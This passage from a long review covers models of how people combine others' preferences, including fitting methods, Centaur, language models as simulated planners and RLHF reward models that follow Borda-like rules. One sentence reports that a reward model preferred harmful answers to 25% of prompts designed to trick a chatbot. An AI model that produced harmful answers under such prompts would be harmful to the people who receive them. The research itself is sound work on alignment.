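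Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offer a different account, in which people add up everyone's welfare but give some people more weight. The weights come from six kinds of relationship: being oneself, being kin, belonging to the same group, being a person at all, having a history of mutual help, and belonging to a wider circle of people who cooperate. For a planner with no stake and no personal attachments, the model amounts to choosing the option with the largest value of

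$$\sum_j m_j u_j, \qquad m_j = \sum_p w_p f_{pj},$$

where $u_j$ is the benefit to person $j$, $w_p$ is the weight on relationship $p$, and $f_{pj}$ is 1 if the planner has that relationship with person $j$ and 0 otherwise. If the weight is 0.1 for being a person and 0.2 for belonging to the planner's group, a stranger counts for 0.1 and a fellow member for 0.3.

Suppose group 1 consists of the planner's fellow members, and the planner counts each dollar they save as three dollars saved by strangers. A is then worth 3 × 20 + 90 + 90 = 240, and B is worth 175. C is worth 275 when it saves each group $55 and 125 when it saves each group $25. The planner therefore picks C in the first case and A in the second, as would someone following the Nash product. We can distinguish the two rules by swapping the savings of groups 1 and 2. The products don't change, but A is now worth 380 to the planner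 who favors group 1, so that planner picks A over C even when C saves each group $55.

The account also explains where the weights might come from. A child who watches adults make choices needs to infer only a few weights, rather than a separate attitude to every person, and can then apply them to people they have never met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners adopt the weights of people they value and revise them to fit their own attachments, so someone who grows fond of one outsider may come to care more about that person's whole group. Their simulation of a society of 20 agents shows that such learning is possible, but not that children learn this way.

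The model is less useful for planners who choose for strangers. With no special relationships, all the weights are equal, so the model predicts that the planner will maximize the sum, which Moore and colleagues' participants usually did not do. We could make the model fit their choices by assuming that an extra dollar adds less welfare as savings grow, but then that assumption, rather than the weights on relationships, would explain the preference for equal savings.

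### Tracking other people's choices

Members of a real group can watch one another instead of imagining what others would accept. In *Neural mechanisms underlying human consensus decision-making*, Suzuki, Adachi and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of 20 people as each made decisions with up to five others outside the scanner. In each of 40 rounds, the group chose between two everyday items. They got an item only if everyone picked it. Otherwise they chose again, and if they never agreed, they got nothing. According to Cognitive Atlas' *consensus decision-making task*, a control condition replaced the other people with a computer algorithm.

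Participants combined three things: their own preference, what the majority had chosen before, and how firmly the others seemed to stick to each option. Suppose you are deciding with five others and slightly prefer a mug to a pen. Three of them have just chosen the pen but keep changing their minds, while the other two have chosen the mug every time. You might switch to the pen if you only counted supporters, but noticing that the mug's supporters were holding firm might keep you with the mug.

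Activity in separate brain regions tracked the three quantities, and another region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, combined them. This supports one part of imagined bargaining, that people estimate how hard others will hold out. It doesn't show that they consider what would be fair. Participants needed everyone's agreement to get an item they wanted, so they may have given way to a stubborn majority purely out of self-interest.

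### How to observe the steps

Response times can help distinguish between two strategies that lead to the same choice but find different cases hard. In evidence-accumulation models, people take longer when the evidence barely favors one option. Suppose a planner must choose between saving three groups $20, $90 and $90 and saving each group $55. The choice is close for a planner who multiplies the savings, because the products are 162,000 and 166,375. It is easy for one who compares only the smallest savings, $20 and $55. A planner who answers quickly and consistently is therefore more likely to be comparing the smallest savings.

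A fast answer does not by itself show that a strategy is simple or instinctive. In 2015 Ian Krajbich, Björn Bartling, Todd Hare and Ernst Fehr made the link between speed and selfishness appear, disappear or reverse by changing the amounts of money on offer. Researchers need to compare choices whose options are equally close in value to the person choosing.

Eye movements could show which numbers people compare. Someone checking for equality has to look back and forth within a proposal, while someone counting supporters compares proposals one group at a time. A person who avoids the worst outcome should return to the smallest figures. In 2016, Ting Jiang, Jan Potters and Yukihiko Funaki tracked the eye movements of participants dividing money among three people. The motives inferred from eye movements, such as raising the total or helping whoever had least, broadly matched those inferred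 from choices.

Time pressure would test the claim that people save effort. If imagined bargaining is slow and rules are fast, people in a hurry should more often say that Hank must refuse the $1 million. Levine and colleagues predict that people would approve of more rule-breaking if an experimenter encouraged them to imagine a negotiation. The experimenter would have to check that hurried participants had read the offer, since missing it would also make them more likely to say that Hank must refuse.

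Changing the display can make one step easier without changing the outcomes, as Moore and colleagues' charts did for multiplication. Ambuehl and Bernheim's three layouts did something similar for rankings. Their planners made broadly similar choices across the layouts, so they were probably not just reacting to whatever was most visible on the page.

### Can imagined agreement explain everything?

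What people would agree to depends on what each of them gets if talks fail. A modeler who is free to choose these fallbacks can fit almost any judgement. Suppose two people have $10 to share, the second gets nothing without a deal, and the first would get $d$ dollars anyway. If the first person's share is $x$, the Nash product is $(x-d)(10-x)$, which is largest when

$$x = \frac{10+d}{2}.$$

The first person gets $5 with no fallback, $7 with a fallback of $4, and $9 with a fallback of $8. Giving the fallback to the second person instead produces every split that favors them. So if a planner gives someone $7, we can always say that the planner imagined a $4 fallback for that person.

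Proponents can reply that a modeler can choose the fallbacks before seeing the answers. In the study of Hank, for example, the compensation figures came from a separate group of people. The formula also predicts that judgements will give a person $1 more for every $2 added to their fallback. A planner who splits the money evenly regardless of the fallbacks is not following the formula.

Another difficulty is that the formula gives less to someone who will go hungry without a deal, because their bargaining position is weak, whereas many planners would want to give them more. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power are still owed basic rights. The theory could accommodate this by supposing that the imagined parties don't know who will be in the weak position, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed. But a modeler who can switch between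 the two versions after seeing the answers can again explain either one.

The existence of rules doesn't settle the matter either, because people who cared only about total welfare would also benefit from quick rules that usually increase it. People could also make judgements that match hypothetical agreements without ever simulating one. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) responds to 27 commentaries on the theory, including one titled "Moral cognition is contractualist, but does not work by simulating a bargaining process".

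The people who told Hank to refuse every offer are the hardest to classify. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them may have imagined a negotiation with a neighbor who would be outraged whatever Hank paid. Others may care a great deal about following rules of any kind. If we allow both explanations without further evidence, no refusal can count as evidence against imagined bargaining. The researchers therefore propose telling such people that the neighbor would gladly accept the damage in return for suitable compensation, but is out of town and can't be asked. Someone who follows the rule about property should still tell Hank to refuse, while someone who pictured an outraged neighbor should now be more willing to let him take the money.

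## Fitting the model and testing it on new cases

Planners don't always follow even their favorite rule, so a modeler with a shortlist of rules and a set of choices still needs an error model, which specifies how choices depart from a rule. The modeler can then find the rule that best fits each person, estimate how common each rule is in the population, and look for patterns that none of the rules explain. The last step is to predict choices that weren't used to fit the model.

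### Fitting one person

In the simplest error model, a planner follows a rule except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, when they pick one of the three options at random. A random pick agrees with the rule a third of the time. Each choice therefore matches the rule with probability $1-2\varepsilon/3$, and each of the other two options has probability $\varepsilon/3$. If $k$ of a planner's 17 choices match the rule, the probability of that exact set of choices, known as the likelihood, is

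$$L(\varepsilon) = \left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)^{17-k}.$$

It is highest when the expected share of mismatches, $2\varepsilon/3$, equals the observed share, $(17-k)/17$.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices matched | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Best-fitting $\varepsilon$ | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Likelihood | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 950,000 |

The planner's choices are about 500 times as probable under rule 1 as under rule 2, although rule 1 matches only three more of them. This is strong evidence for rule 1 over rule 2, but a rule that nobody has thought of might match all 17 choices.

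Constant errors are not very realistic, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. In the softmax model, the probability of choosing option A over option B depends on the gap between their values:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V_A-V_B)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose a planner values each proposal at the logarithm of its Nash product, with $\beta = 4$. Between savings of $20, $80 and $80 and savings of $55 for each group, the gap is only 0.26, so the planner picks the equal proposal 74% of the time. If the equal proposal saves each group only $30, the gap is 1.56 in the other direction, and the planner rejects it 99.8% of the time. A "wrong" answer in the first case is therefore hardly evidence against the Nash product, while a wrong answer in the second is strong evidence. The constant-error model treats them alike.

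### Why vague rules need a penalty

Suppose a third rule permits the chosen option in all 17 cases, but in 12 of them it allows a tie between two options. If we count any permitted choice as a match, this rule beats rule 1 by 17 to 15. By the same standard, a rule that always permitted all three options would also score 17, although it predicts nothing.

We can avoid this by making each rule divide its probability among the options it allows. The third rule then gives a probability of one half to each of the 12 choices where it allows a tie, so its likelihood is $(1/2)^{12}$, or 1 in 4,096, which is less than half the likelihood of rule 1. If the third rule had allowed ties in only 10 cases, its likelihood would be 1 in 1,024, which is higher than that of rule 1.

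Rules with adjustable numbers need a penalty too. A scoring rule with an adjustable $s$ always fits at least as well as Borda, because setting $s$ to one half gives Borda. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which lower scores are better, adds two points for each adjustable number, so $s$ is worth including only if it makes the observed choices at least 2.7 times as probable as Borda does. A longer shortlist of rules also makes it more likely that one will fit by luck. This is a good reason to fit the rules to simulated planners who choose at random, as Ambuehl and Bernheim did, and see how well the best rule appears to fit.

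### From individuals to a population

Assigning each planner to their best-fitting rule and counting the planners assigned to each can make rare rules look more common than they are. Suppose 60% of planners follow rule A with $\varepsilon = 0.18$, nobody follows rule B, and the two rules differ in only one of the 17 cases. In that case, about 6% of A's followers will pick B's option by mistake, so around 3.5% of the population will seem to follow rule B.

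A mixture model takes these mistakes into account by estimating the shares directly. If $\pi_k$ is the share of people who follow rule $k$, and $L_{ik}$ is the likelihood of person $i$'s choices under that rule, then the likelihood of person $i$'s choices is

$$L_i = \sum_k \pi_k L_{ik}.$$

The modeler looks for the shares and error rates that make everyone's choices most probable. One method is to guess the shares and use them to calculate how likely each person is to follow each rule. Averaging each rule's probabilities across people gives new shares, and the modeler repeats the process until the estimates barely change.

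The share of people who follow each rule also affects what we conclude about individuals. If 5% of people follow rule 1 and 95% follow rule 2, a planner whose choices are 500 times as probable under rule 1 as under rule 2 has about a 96% chance of following rule 1. If only 1% follow rule 1, the chance is about 83%.

A single rule fitted to the whole population may not describe any real planner. Suppose half of planners have an $s$ of 0.4 and the other half 0.9, for an average of 0.65. Suppose also that the compromise option wins in one profile if $s$ is above 1/2, and in another if $s$ is above 3/4. A planner with the average $s$ would choose the compromise in the first profile and reject it in the second. Apart from mistakes, no real planner would do this, because half choose the compromise both times and the other half reject it both times.

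*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly found that a mixture of orderings predicted new choices by seven language models better than a single ordering did. Two models could also appear to agree on average even though the separate orderings behind their choices conflicted.

### Finding what the rules miss

Ambuehl and Bernheim had only 17 cases, so they could look for missing rules by grouping planners who made similar choices. This is impractical when people face millions of different cases. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) presents a method for such data and tests it on the Moral Machine, a website where people decided which of two groups a driverless car should kill. The site collected about forty million decisions from people in more than 200 countries.

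The researchers used about 15 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their simple model gave each type of character a weight and added up the weights in each group. It also had separate penalties for swerving to save a group and for saving a group that was crossing illegally. They then trained a neural network on the same information, with almost no theory to restrict it.

It seems natural to improve the simple model by looking at the cases where it differs most from the data. But the largest differences are often due to noise. If $f$ is people's true tendency to choose an option, $g$ is the simple model's prediction, and the data contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared difference between the data and the model is

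$$\text{average of } (f-g)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

A neural network trained on enough data can estimate $f$ for a dilemma more accurately than the data for that dilemma alone, because it also learns from similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the simple model's predictions differed most from the network's.

| Dilemma | Let the human side die | Simple model | Neural network |
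|---|---|---|---|
| Four humans or four animals | 99% of 649 people | 12% | 17% |
| Humans crossing illegally or animals crossing legally | 30% of 2,541 people | 70% | 27% |

The first dilemma had the largest gap between the simple model and the data. But in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people let the humans die, so the simple model was probably about right. Chance can't explain the first dilemma's extreme result among 649 people, so perhaps something went wrong in recording their answers. In the second dilemma, the network's prediction matched the data, and the simple model was wrong because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between humans and animals. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals, and repeated the process with other groups of errors.

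This kind of search can find patterns that are due only to chance, so the researchers tested three of their discoveries in new experiments. One was that people are less willing to save criminals than other humans when the alternative is to save a dog. All 18 comparisons supported it, with people saving criminals 11% to 28% less often. The other two experiments also mostly came out as predicted.

The Moral Machine's sample is large but not representative. People chose to visit the site, and those who answered its optional survey were mostly men, mostly college-educated, and mostly in their twenties or thirties. More visitors of the same kind would reduce random error without correcting that bias. The dilemmas also provide limited evidence about how people combine preferences. Everyone in them presumably wants to survive, so the dilemmas show how people weigh one life against another, but not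 how they decide when some people want an outcome more than others do.

### Predicting new choices

A modeler can test predictions on new cases, new people or new settings. If we fit a planner's $s$ to 12 profiles and predict the other five, we learn whether the rule describes that planner's choices in general. To predict the choices of planners we haven't observed, we can use only the mix of rules in the population. Testing in a new setting, such as choosing a meal instead of a work task, shows whether the rule or its weights change. Holding back a random fifth of the decisions, as Agrawal and colleagues did, is a weaker test of transfer, because those decisions come from the same website and the same kinds of dilemma.

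No model can predict people perfectly if they answer the same question differently on different occasions. The planner who follows rule 1 with $\varepsilon = 0.18$ makes the rule's choice 88% of the time. Even someone who knew the rule exactly could do no better than 88%, so this is the ceiling on accuracy. We can estimate it with Birnbaum's method of asking each question twice. The planner would give the same answer both times with probability

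$$0.882^2 + 0.059^2 + 0.059^2 \approx 0.79.$$

A model can therefore predict people's choices more accurately than people agree with themselves, so 85% accuracy on this planner's choices is not suspiciously high.

It helps to report accuracy as a share of the possible improvement over guessing:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}}.$$

If a model predicts 80% of the planner's choices, and guessing would get 33%, it achieves about 85% of the possible improvement.

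The ceiling also depends on what information the model is given. If half of people always choose A and the other half always choose B, a model that predicts the same choice for everyone can be right only half the time, but one that is told who is choosing could always be right. Agrawal and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 80.4% for models that make the same prediction for everyone, by using everyone's answers to a dilemma to predict those same answers. This is somewhat too high, because a dilemma that only one person answered would be predicted perfectly. Their simple model reached 75.6% at first and 76.8% after the additions, which matched the neural network's accuracy and was about 88% of the possible improvement over guessing. A model that used each participant's earlier choices might exceed 80.4%.

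### Centaur

Neural networks trained from scratch need a lot of data. In the Moral Machine study, the network did worse than the simple models on small samples, so it would be a poor choice for data from a few hundred planners. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to avoid this problem by starting with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and called the result Centaur.

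Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments used to compare them. On average, its score was equivalent to assigning a 64% probability to the choice the participant made, compared with 57% for the specialized models. It also beat a specialized model on a familiar task with a new story, and on a gambling task with three options, even though its training data had no gambling tasks with exactly three.

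Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study a problem similar to that of May's marriage partners. People had seen four experts' ratings of two products and chosen one. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation, that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. A weighted average of the two strategies fitted about as well as Centaur (AIC of 71.7 against 72.5) and much better than the original rule (181.7). The researchers thus used Centaur to find a simple rule for combining opinions that can be checked without Centaur.

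Critics doubt that we can learn much about how people think from Centaur's accuracy. Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, and Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in those sequences. Centaur still beat specialized models when it wasn't given the task description, but on other tasks it did worse than such models when it wasn't given the earlier choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) found that Centaur also beat specialized models on four tasks when the instructions were missing or told it to always answer "J". It did better with the correct instructions, though, so its predictions depended at least partly on them.

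Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why good predictions can come from the wrong process. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 turns, then the other does. People usually switch after a few losses. A model that repeats the person's last choice will predict almost every turn, but it may never switch when it plays by itself. When Centaur played by itself, it switched less clearly than people do, and in some runs it didn't switch at all. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like results when Centaur played a different gambling task, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't show the main effect that task was designed to measure, which is exploring more when more turns are left.

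Science (2025) reported other critics' objections that Centaur can recall more digits than a person could and respond at superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) notes that Centaur reads a text version of experiments that people often did with pictures and time limits, and suggests giving people the text version too. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, even a model that passed such tests might not explain anything. A modeler who only needs predictions can accept that objection, but should still check that the model responds to the preferences in each case and doesn't just continue a planner's earlier pattern.

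### Language models as simulated planners

If language models chose as people do, researchers could try out thousands of preference profiles before recruiting anyone. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested whether they do, using experiments with more than 208,000 participants. The training that turns a language model into a useful assistant made it worse at predicting people, and the gap was wider in newer models. Describing a participant's age, nationality and other characteristics to the model hardly improved its predictions of that person's choices. Researchers therefore still need to fit a model to each real planner rather than rely on simulated ones. Further training can also make models more like people, as Centaur improved on tasks it had not been trained on.

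Experiments with economic games give similarly mixed results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models' answers resembled people's at the group level but depended on the prompt and became less varied as the models became more capable. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructed published experiments and found that simulated participants fell short in specific ways. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), the language model Gemma's choices seemed to give more weight to avoiding having more than others (0.54) than to avoiding having less (0.45), whereas people usually show the opposite pattern.

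A few tests involve several people's preferences directly. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently, and compared the answers with those of human participants in an earlier study. In one example, two people value three goods as follows:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
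|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Giving good 3 to person 1 and good 1 to person 2 makes them equally happy, at 35 each, but wastes good 2. Giving goods 1 and 3 to person 1 and good 2 to person 2 produces the largest total, 80 + 40 = 120. Giving good 1 to person 1 and the rest to person 2 is best for whoever gets less, with 45 for person 1 and 65 for person 2. In the cases used to compare models with people, people often chose the most equal division, while the models rarely did unless it had some other advantage. But when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of divisions to choose from, two of the four consistently preferred equality. An experimenter who used only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about those two models.

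In the other direct test, by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4 favored the Nash product, as people did. It had trouble with focused cases in which the sum and the product agreed, but it did better than chance on such cases when the gains were drawn at random. Smaller models performed closer to chance throughout. These tests show that models can share some of people's preferences about compromise, but the results may not hold for current models.

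A newer study, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), gave models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing treasure among four pirates. The models gave the most common human answer to between 60% and 82% of the questions, and GPT-5.6 Terra did worse than a much smaller model. There were only about four human answers per question, so the most common one was uncertain. People were also more willing than the models to accept a trade that helped someone else at their own expense. Training two of the models on the human answers didn't solve the problem, and one of them improved mainly by copying the most common response. Because the questions asked about a participant's own share, we wouldn't learn what a planner with no stake would do even if a model imitated the answers successfully.

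For now, simulated planners are most useful for finding confusing instructions or cases that don't distinguish between the rules. Researchers still need data from human participants to determine which rule people follow.

### Signs that a model has failed

A model that fits the original cases well but predicts new ones badly may have fit peculiarities of the original cases. The modeler can investigate by refitting the same rule to the new cases. If it fits well with a different $s$, the planners may be using the same kind of rule with different weights. If it still fits badly, the rule is probably wrong.

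Results that reverse when the wording or display changes are another warning sign. In the pirate study, people judged their share acceptable 73% of the time when asked directly, but kept it only 31% of the time when they could swap with someone else. Han and colleagues treated both answers as judgements of fairness, but a person can find a share acceptable and still want a better one. A modeler who combined the answers to the two questions could mistake this difference for inconsistency or for a change in values.

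Errors in the inputs can also distort the weights. Suppose a dieter gives taste and health equal weight, but half of the variation in their health ratings is random error. If the taste ratings are accurate and unrelated to the health ratings, a standard linear regression will give health only about half the weight of taste, so the dieter will seem to care less about health than they do. Asking for each rating twice lets the modeler measure the random error and correct the weight for it.

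Finally, a model may describe only the culture that supplied the data. Moore and colleagues recruited only Americans, and most of the answers in the pirate study came from the United States and Canada. Two countries with similar averages may still have different mixes of rules. A better test than comparing averages is to estimate the mix in one country and use it unchanged to predict how often people in another will make each pattern of choices.

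## What a description can say about how preferences should be combined

Even if researchers could predict exactly how planners choose for other people, we would still have to decide whether anyone should combine preferences that way. For example, a manager might order one lunch for a team of ten, three of whom are vegetarians.

| Enjoyment | Meat stew | Vegetable curry |
|---|---|---|
| Seven meat-eaters, each | 6 | 5 |
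| Three vegetarians, each | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 42 | 59 |

Curry has the larger total, but the manager thinks vegetarianism is silly and counts the vegetarians' enjoyment at a fifth of its value. Curry is then worth only 35 + 0.2 × 24 = 39.8 to the manager, who orders the stew. A model that gives the vegetarians a weight of 0.2 would predict this choice correctly.

### Reasons to follow the rules people use

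People may see a rule they already use as more legitimate than one a theorist recommends. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should consent to, and assumes that legitimacy depends on respecting the input of those affected. The manager's rule fails that standard because it nearly ignores three of the people who will eat the lunch. Legitimacy therefore supports rules that the affected people share, which may not be the rules of whoever decides. The legitimacy argument for using existing rules is stronger for the German legislators, who chose much as the public did.

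A familiar rule may also be easier to accept. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. This is a practical reason to avoid rules that strike people as bizarre. But people can also accept a rule out of resignation, as when the vegetarians stop complaining about the order and bring sandwiches, so acceptance doesn't make a rule fair.

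People's judgements might also be evidence about what is fair. Researchers describe a case to people with no stake in it, ask what would be just, and compare the answers with what theories of justice imply. The economists Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert discuss such studies in *Empirical Social Choice* (2012). Philosophers already test theories against their own intuitions, and these studies add many other people's.

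In 1984, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados between two people. Jones got 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith got 50 from either fruit. Most respondents (82%) gave Jones eight grapefruits and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams. When similar numbers described how much Jones and Smith liked the fruits, only 28% chose that division. A theory based only on the amounts treats the two cases alike, so these answers are a reason to ask whether needs and tastes should count differently.

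John Rawls thought we should rely on considered judgements, meaning those we make calmly, with enough information and nothing to gain. We should then revise our principles and judgements until they fit together. The manager's order may not qualify as a considered judgement. A manager who thinks the diet is a passing fad might switch to curry on learning that the diet is a religious duty. If so, the original order was partly due to a mistaken belief, and we should give it little weight as evidence about fairness. But even careful reflection may not tell us what to revise. When Andersson and colleagues pointed out conflicts between people's principles and choices, most of those who changed one or the other gave up the principle.

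### Reasons not to

David Hume observed that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. Even if every manager discounts vegetarians' preferences, it doesn't follow that managers should. We would also need a premise such as "managers may discount diets they find silly", which few people would accept once it was stated. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI, between describing a population's norms and endorsing them, and warns that norms may involve exclusion or domination. The arguments from legitimacy, acceptance and considered judgement are meant to supply the missing premise, so they need support beyond the description itself.

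There may also be no single rule to endorse, because people's choices change with the wording. Suppose the manager orders stew when the form reads "three prefer curry" and curry when it reads "three can't eat the stew". A model could predict both choices without showing which to follow. Some shifts are plainly mistakes. In the lung cancer study, the survival and death figures described the same outcomes, so the wording was no reason to choose differently. But the change from vitamins to tastes may have been a good reason for Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents to answer differently. We have to judge which differences matter, because a record of people's choices doesn't show that.

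People who decide for others also tend to discount tastes unlike their own, as many did when they removed options that conflicted with their ideals. But some preferences may deserve to be discounted, such as when a meat-eater wants the stew mainly to annoy the vegetarians. Harsanyi, who argued for the utilitarian sum, thought a planner should leave out preferences based on malice or envy.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls preferences about what other people get "nosy" and explains a paradox that Sen published in 1970. A prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it than have a second person read it. The second person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

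- If the prude decides about the prude's own reading, nobody reading the book beats the prude reading it.
- If the second person decides about their own reading, their reading it beats nobody reading it.
- Both people would rather the prude read it than the second person.

These three results form a circle, so we can't satisfy them all. A planner who ignored what each person wants the other to read would let the second person have the book and leave the prude alone. Discounting people's preferences can therefore protect their freedom. The manager's reason is much worse, but a fitted weight of 0.2 would look the same whether the manager was discounting a diet or spite.

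Finally, a rule that most people use may be unfair to the rest. Seven of the ten team members prefer the stew and might be happy with the manager's rule. Endorsing the most widely used rule also means choosing a rule by plurality, a method that hardly any of the Zurich planners used to choose between tasks.

Dong and colleagues propose a safeguard that lets a group block an option if none of its members approves of it and the share of options they all like better is larger than the share of people outside the group. Suppose the menu has five dishes and the three vegetarians all rank the stew last. They prefer 80% of the dishes to it, and 70% of the team is outside their group, so they can block it. Two vegetarians could not, because 80% of the team would then be outside the group. Three could not block it either if the menu had only stew and curry, because they would prefer only 50% of the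 dishes to it. The protection depends partly on how many dishes the manager considers.

### Predicting, correcting and copying

Whether we should use the manager's weight of 0.2 depends on what we want it for. A caterer who only wants to know how much stew to cook should use it, however unfair it is.

Someone who wants to learn the team's tastes from past orders should use the weight to correct for the manager's bias. Otherwise, they might conclude that the whole team likes stew. With this weight, the manager would order stew even if each vegetarian preferred curry by ten points, because 3 × 10 × 0.2 = 6 is less than the meat-eaters' combined preference for stew, which is 7. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the order about what the vegetarians want.

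Corrections can be wrong too. Stanford's chapter describes a smart pantry that records someone always eating Doritos and infers that they prefer them, when the cause may be habit. But we can't correct for habit without some idea of what the person really wants. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether such "true" values correspond to anything real. They also worry that corrections could remove useful information or be used to discard inconvenient feedback. The manager could defend the discount this way, by saying it corrects for a fad.

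An automated system that ordered lunch using the same weight would be copying the manager, and the vegetarians could fairly ask its designers to justify that.

### How a reward model can follow the Borda rule

AI developers were already combining people's preferences before Nandi's 2018 post. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In training the reward model, developers usually assume that people choose between answers according to the softmax model, with the scores as values and $\beta = 1$.

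This works well if people agree apart from random errors. If they disagree, the scores amount to a collective decision. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the reward model then ranks answers by the Borda rule, if people compare every pair equally often and the model can give each answer any score.

For example, in one of the Zurich profiles, two people rank three answers A, B, C, and three people rank them C, A, B. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for A, 1.24 for C and 0 for B.

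| | Share of people | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 100% | 82% |
| Prefer A to C | 40% | 58% |
| Prefer C to B | 60% | 78% |

No set of scores can match all three shares. In the best fit, each answer's predicted shares have the same total as its actual shares. For A, the predicted shares are 82 and 58 and the actual shares are 100 and 40, so both total 140. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted share against every other answer, so the answer with the largest actual total must get the highest score. The Borda rule gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above another answer, so it also picks the answer with the largest total.

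A therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people prefer C. Most of the Zurich planners also chose A in this profile. But in another profile, most of them chose an option that everyone ranked second, which the Borda rule would not pick. So a reward model that follows the Borda rule doesn't reliably copy how people combine preferences, even if everyone answers honestly.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Most students are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, even though poorer students badly need to know about them. A reward model trained on the team's comparisons would likewise score stew above curry, because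 seven of the ten prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always correctly rank options by their average benefit from comparisons alone.

They proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer and tested this on data in which some people had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. The best version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so for 13%. It was slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers (66.2% accuracy against 68.2%). Judging an answer by its worst plausible score resembles maximin, but applied to conflicting standards instead of people.

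### What later work added

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics behind the Borda result back to Ernst Zermelo. They also point out that many developers replace people's separate answers with a majority vote before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. This changes the winner in the example with five people. C wins two such votes and A wins one, so C now gets the highest score.

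Near-copies can also change the winner. Suppose B is a slightly worse paraphrase of A. If people had compared only A and C, C would have won with 60%. But A easily beats B, so adding B puts A ahead of C. Maskin's defense of the Borda rule doesn't help here, because B's position in the rankings reflects only its resemblance to A, not how strongly people feel. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this problem is more serious for chatbots than for most elections.

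Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because they have to generalize to answers nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues) proves that when a model scores answers by a weighted sum of their features, standard training can make it rank one answer above another even if everyone prefers the second. The Borda rule never does this, so it describes such models only approximately. The paper also presents a method that avoids the problem.

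### Choosing the rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. In one of their proposals, several people rank the answers to each question, and developers combine the rankings by an explicit rule before training the reward model. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulates what a representative population would choose collectively. Conitzer and colleagues expect such methods to be fairer, more accurate about facts and more widely accepted, but they don't test these predictions.

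Social choice theory doesn't pick the rule by itself. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

The Borda rule picks C. A runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and then picks A over B by 12 votes to 11. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A method called ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

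A descriptive model could help a developer choose between these rules. Every scoring rule with $s$ above 3/7 picks C, so most of the Zurich planners would probably pick C too. A developer who wants users to recognize the rule as their own therefore has some reason to prefer C, but only if those users combine preferences much as students in Zurich do.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

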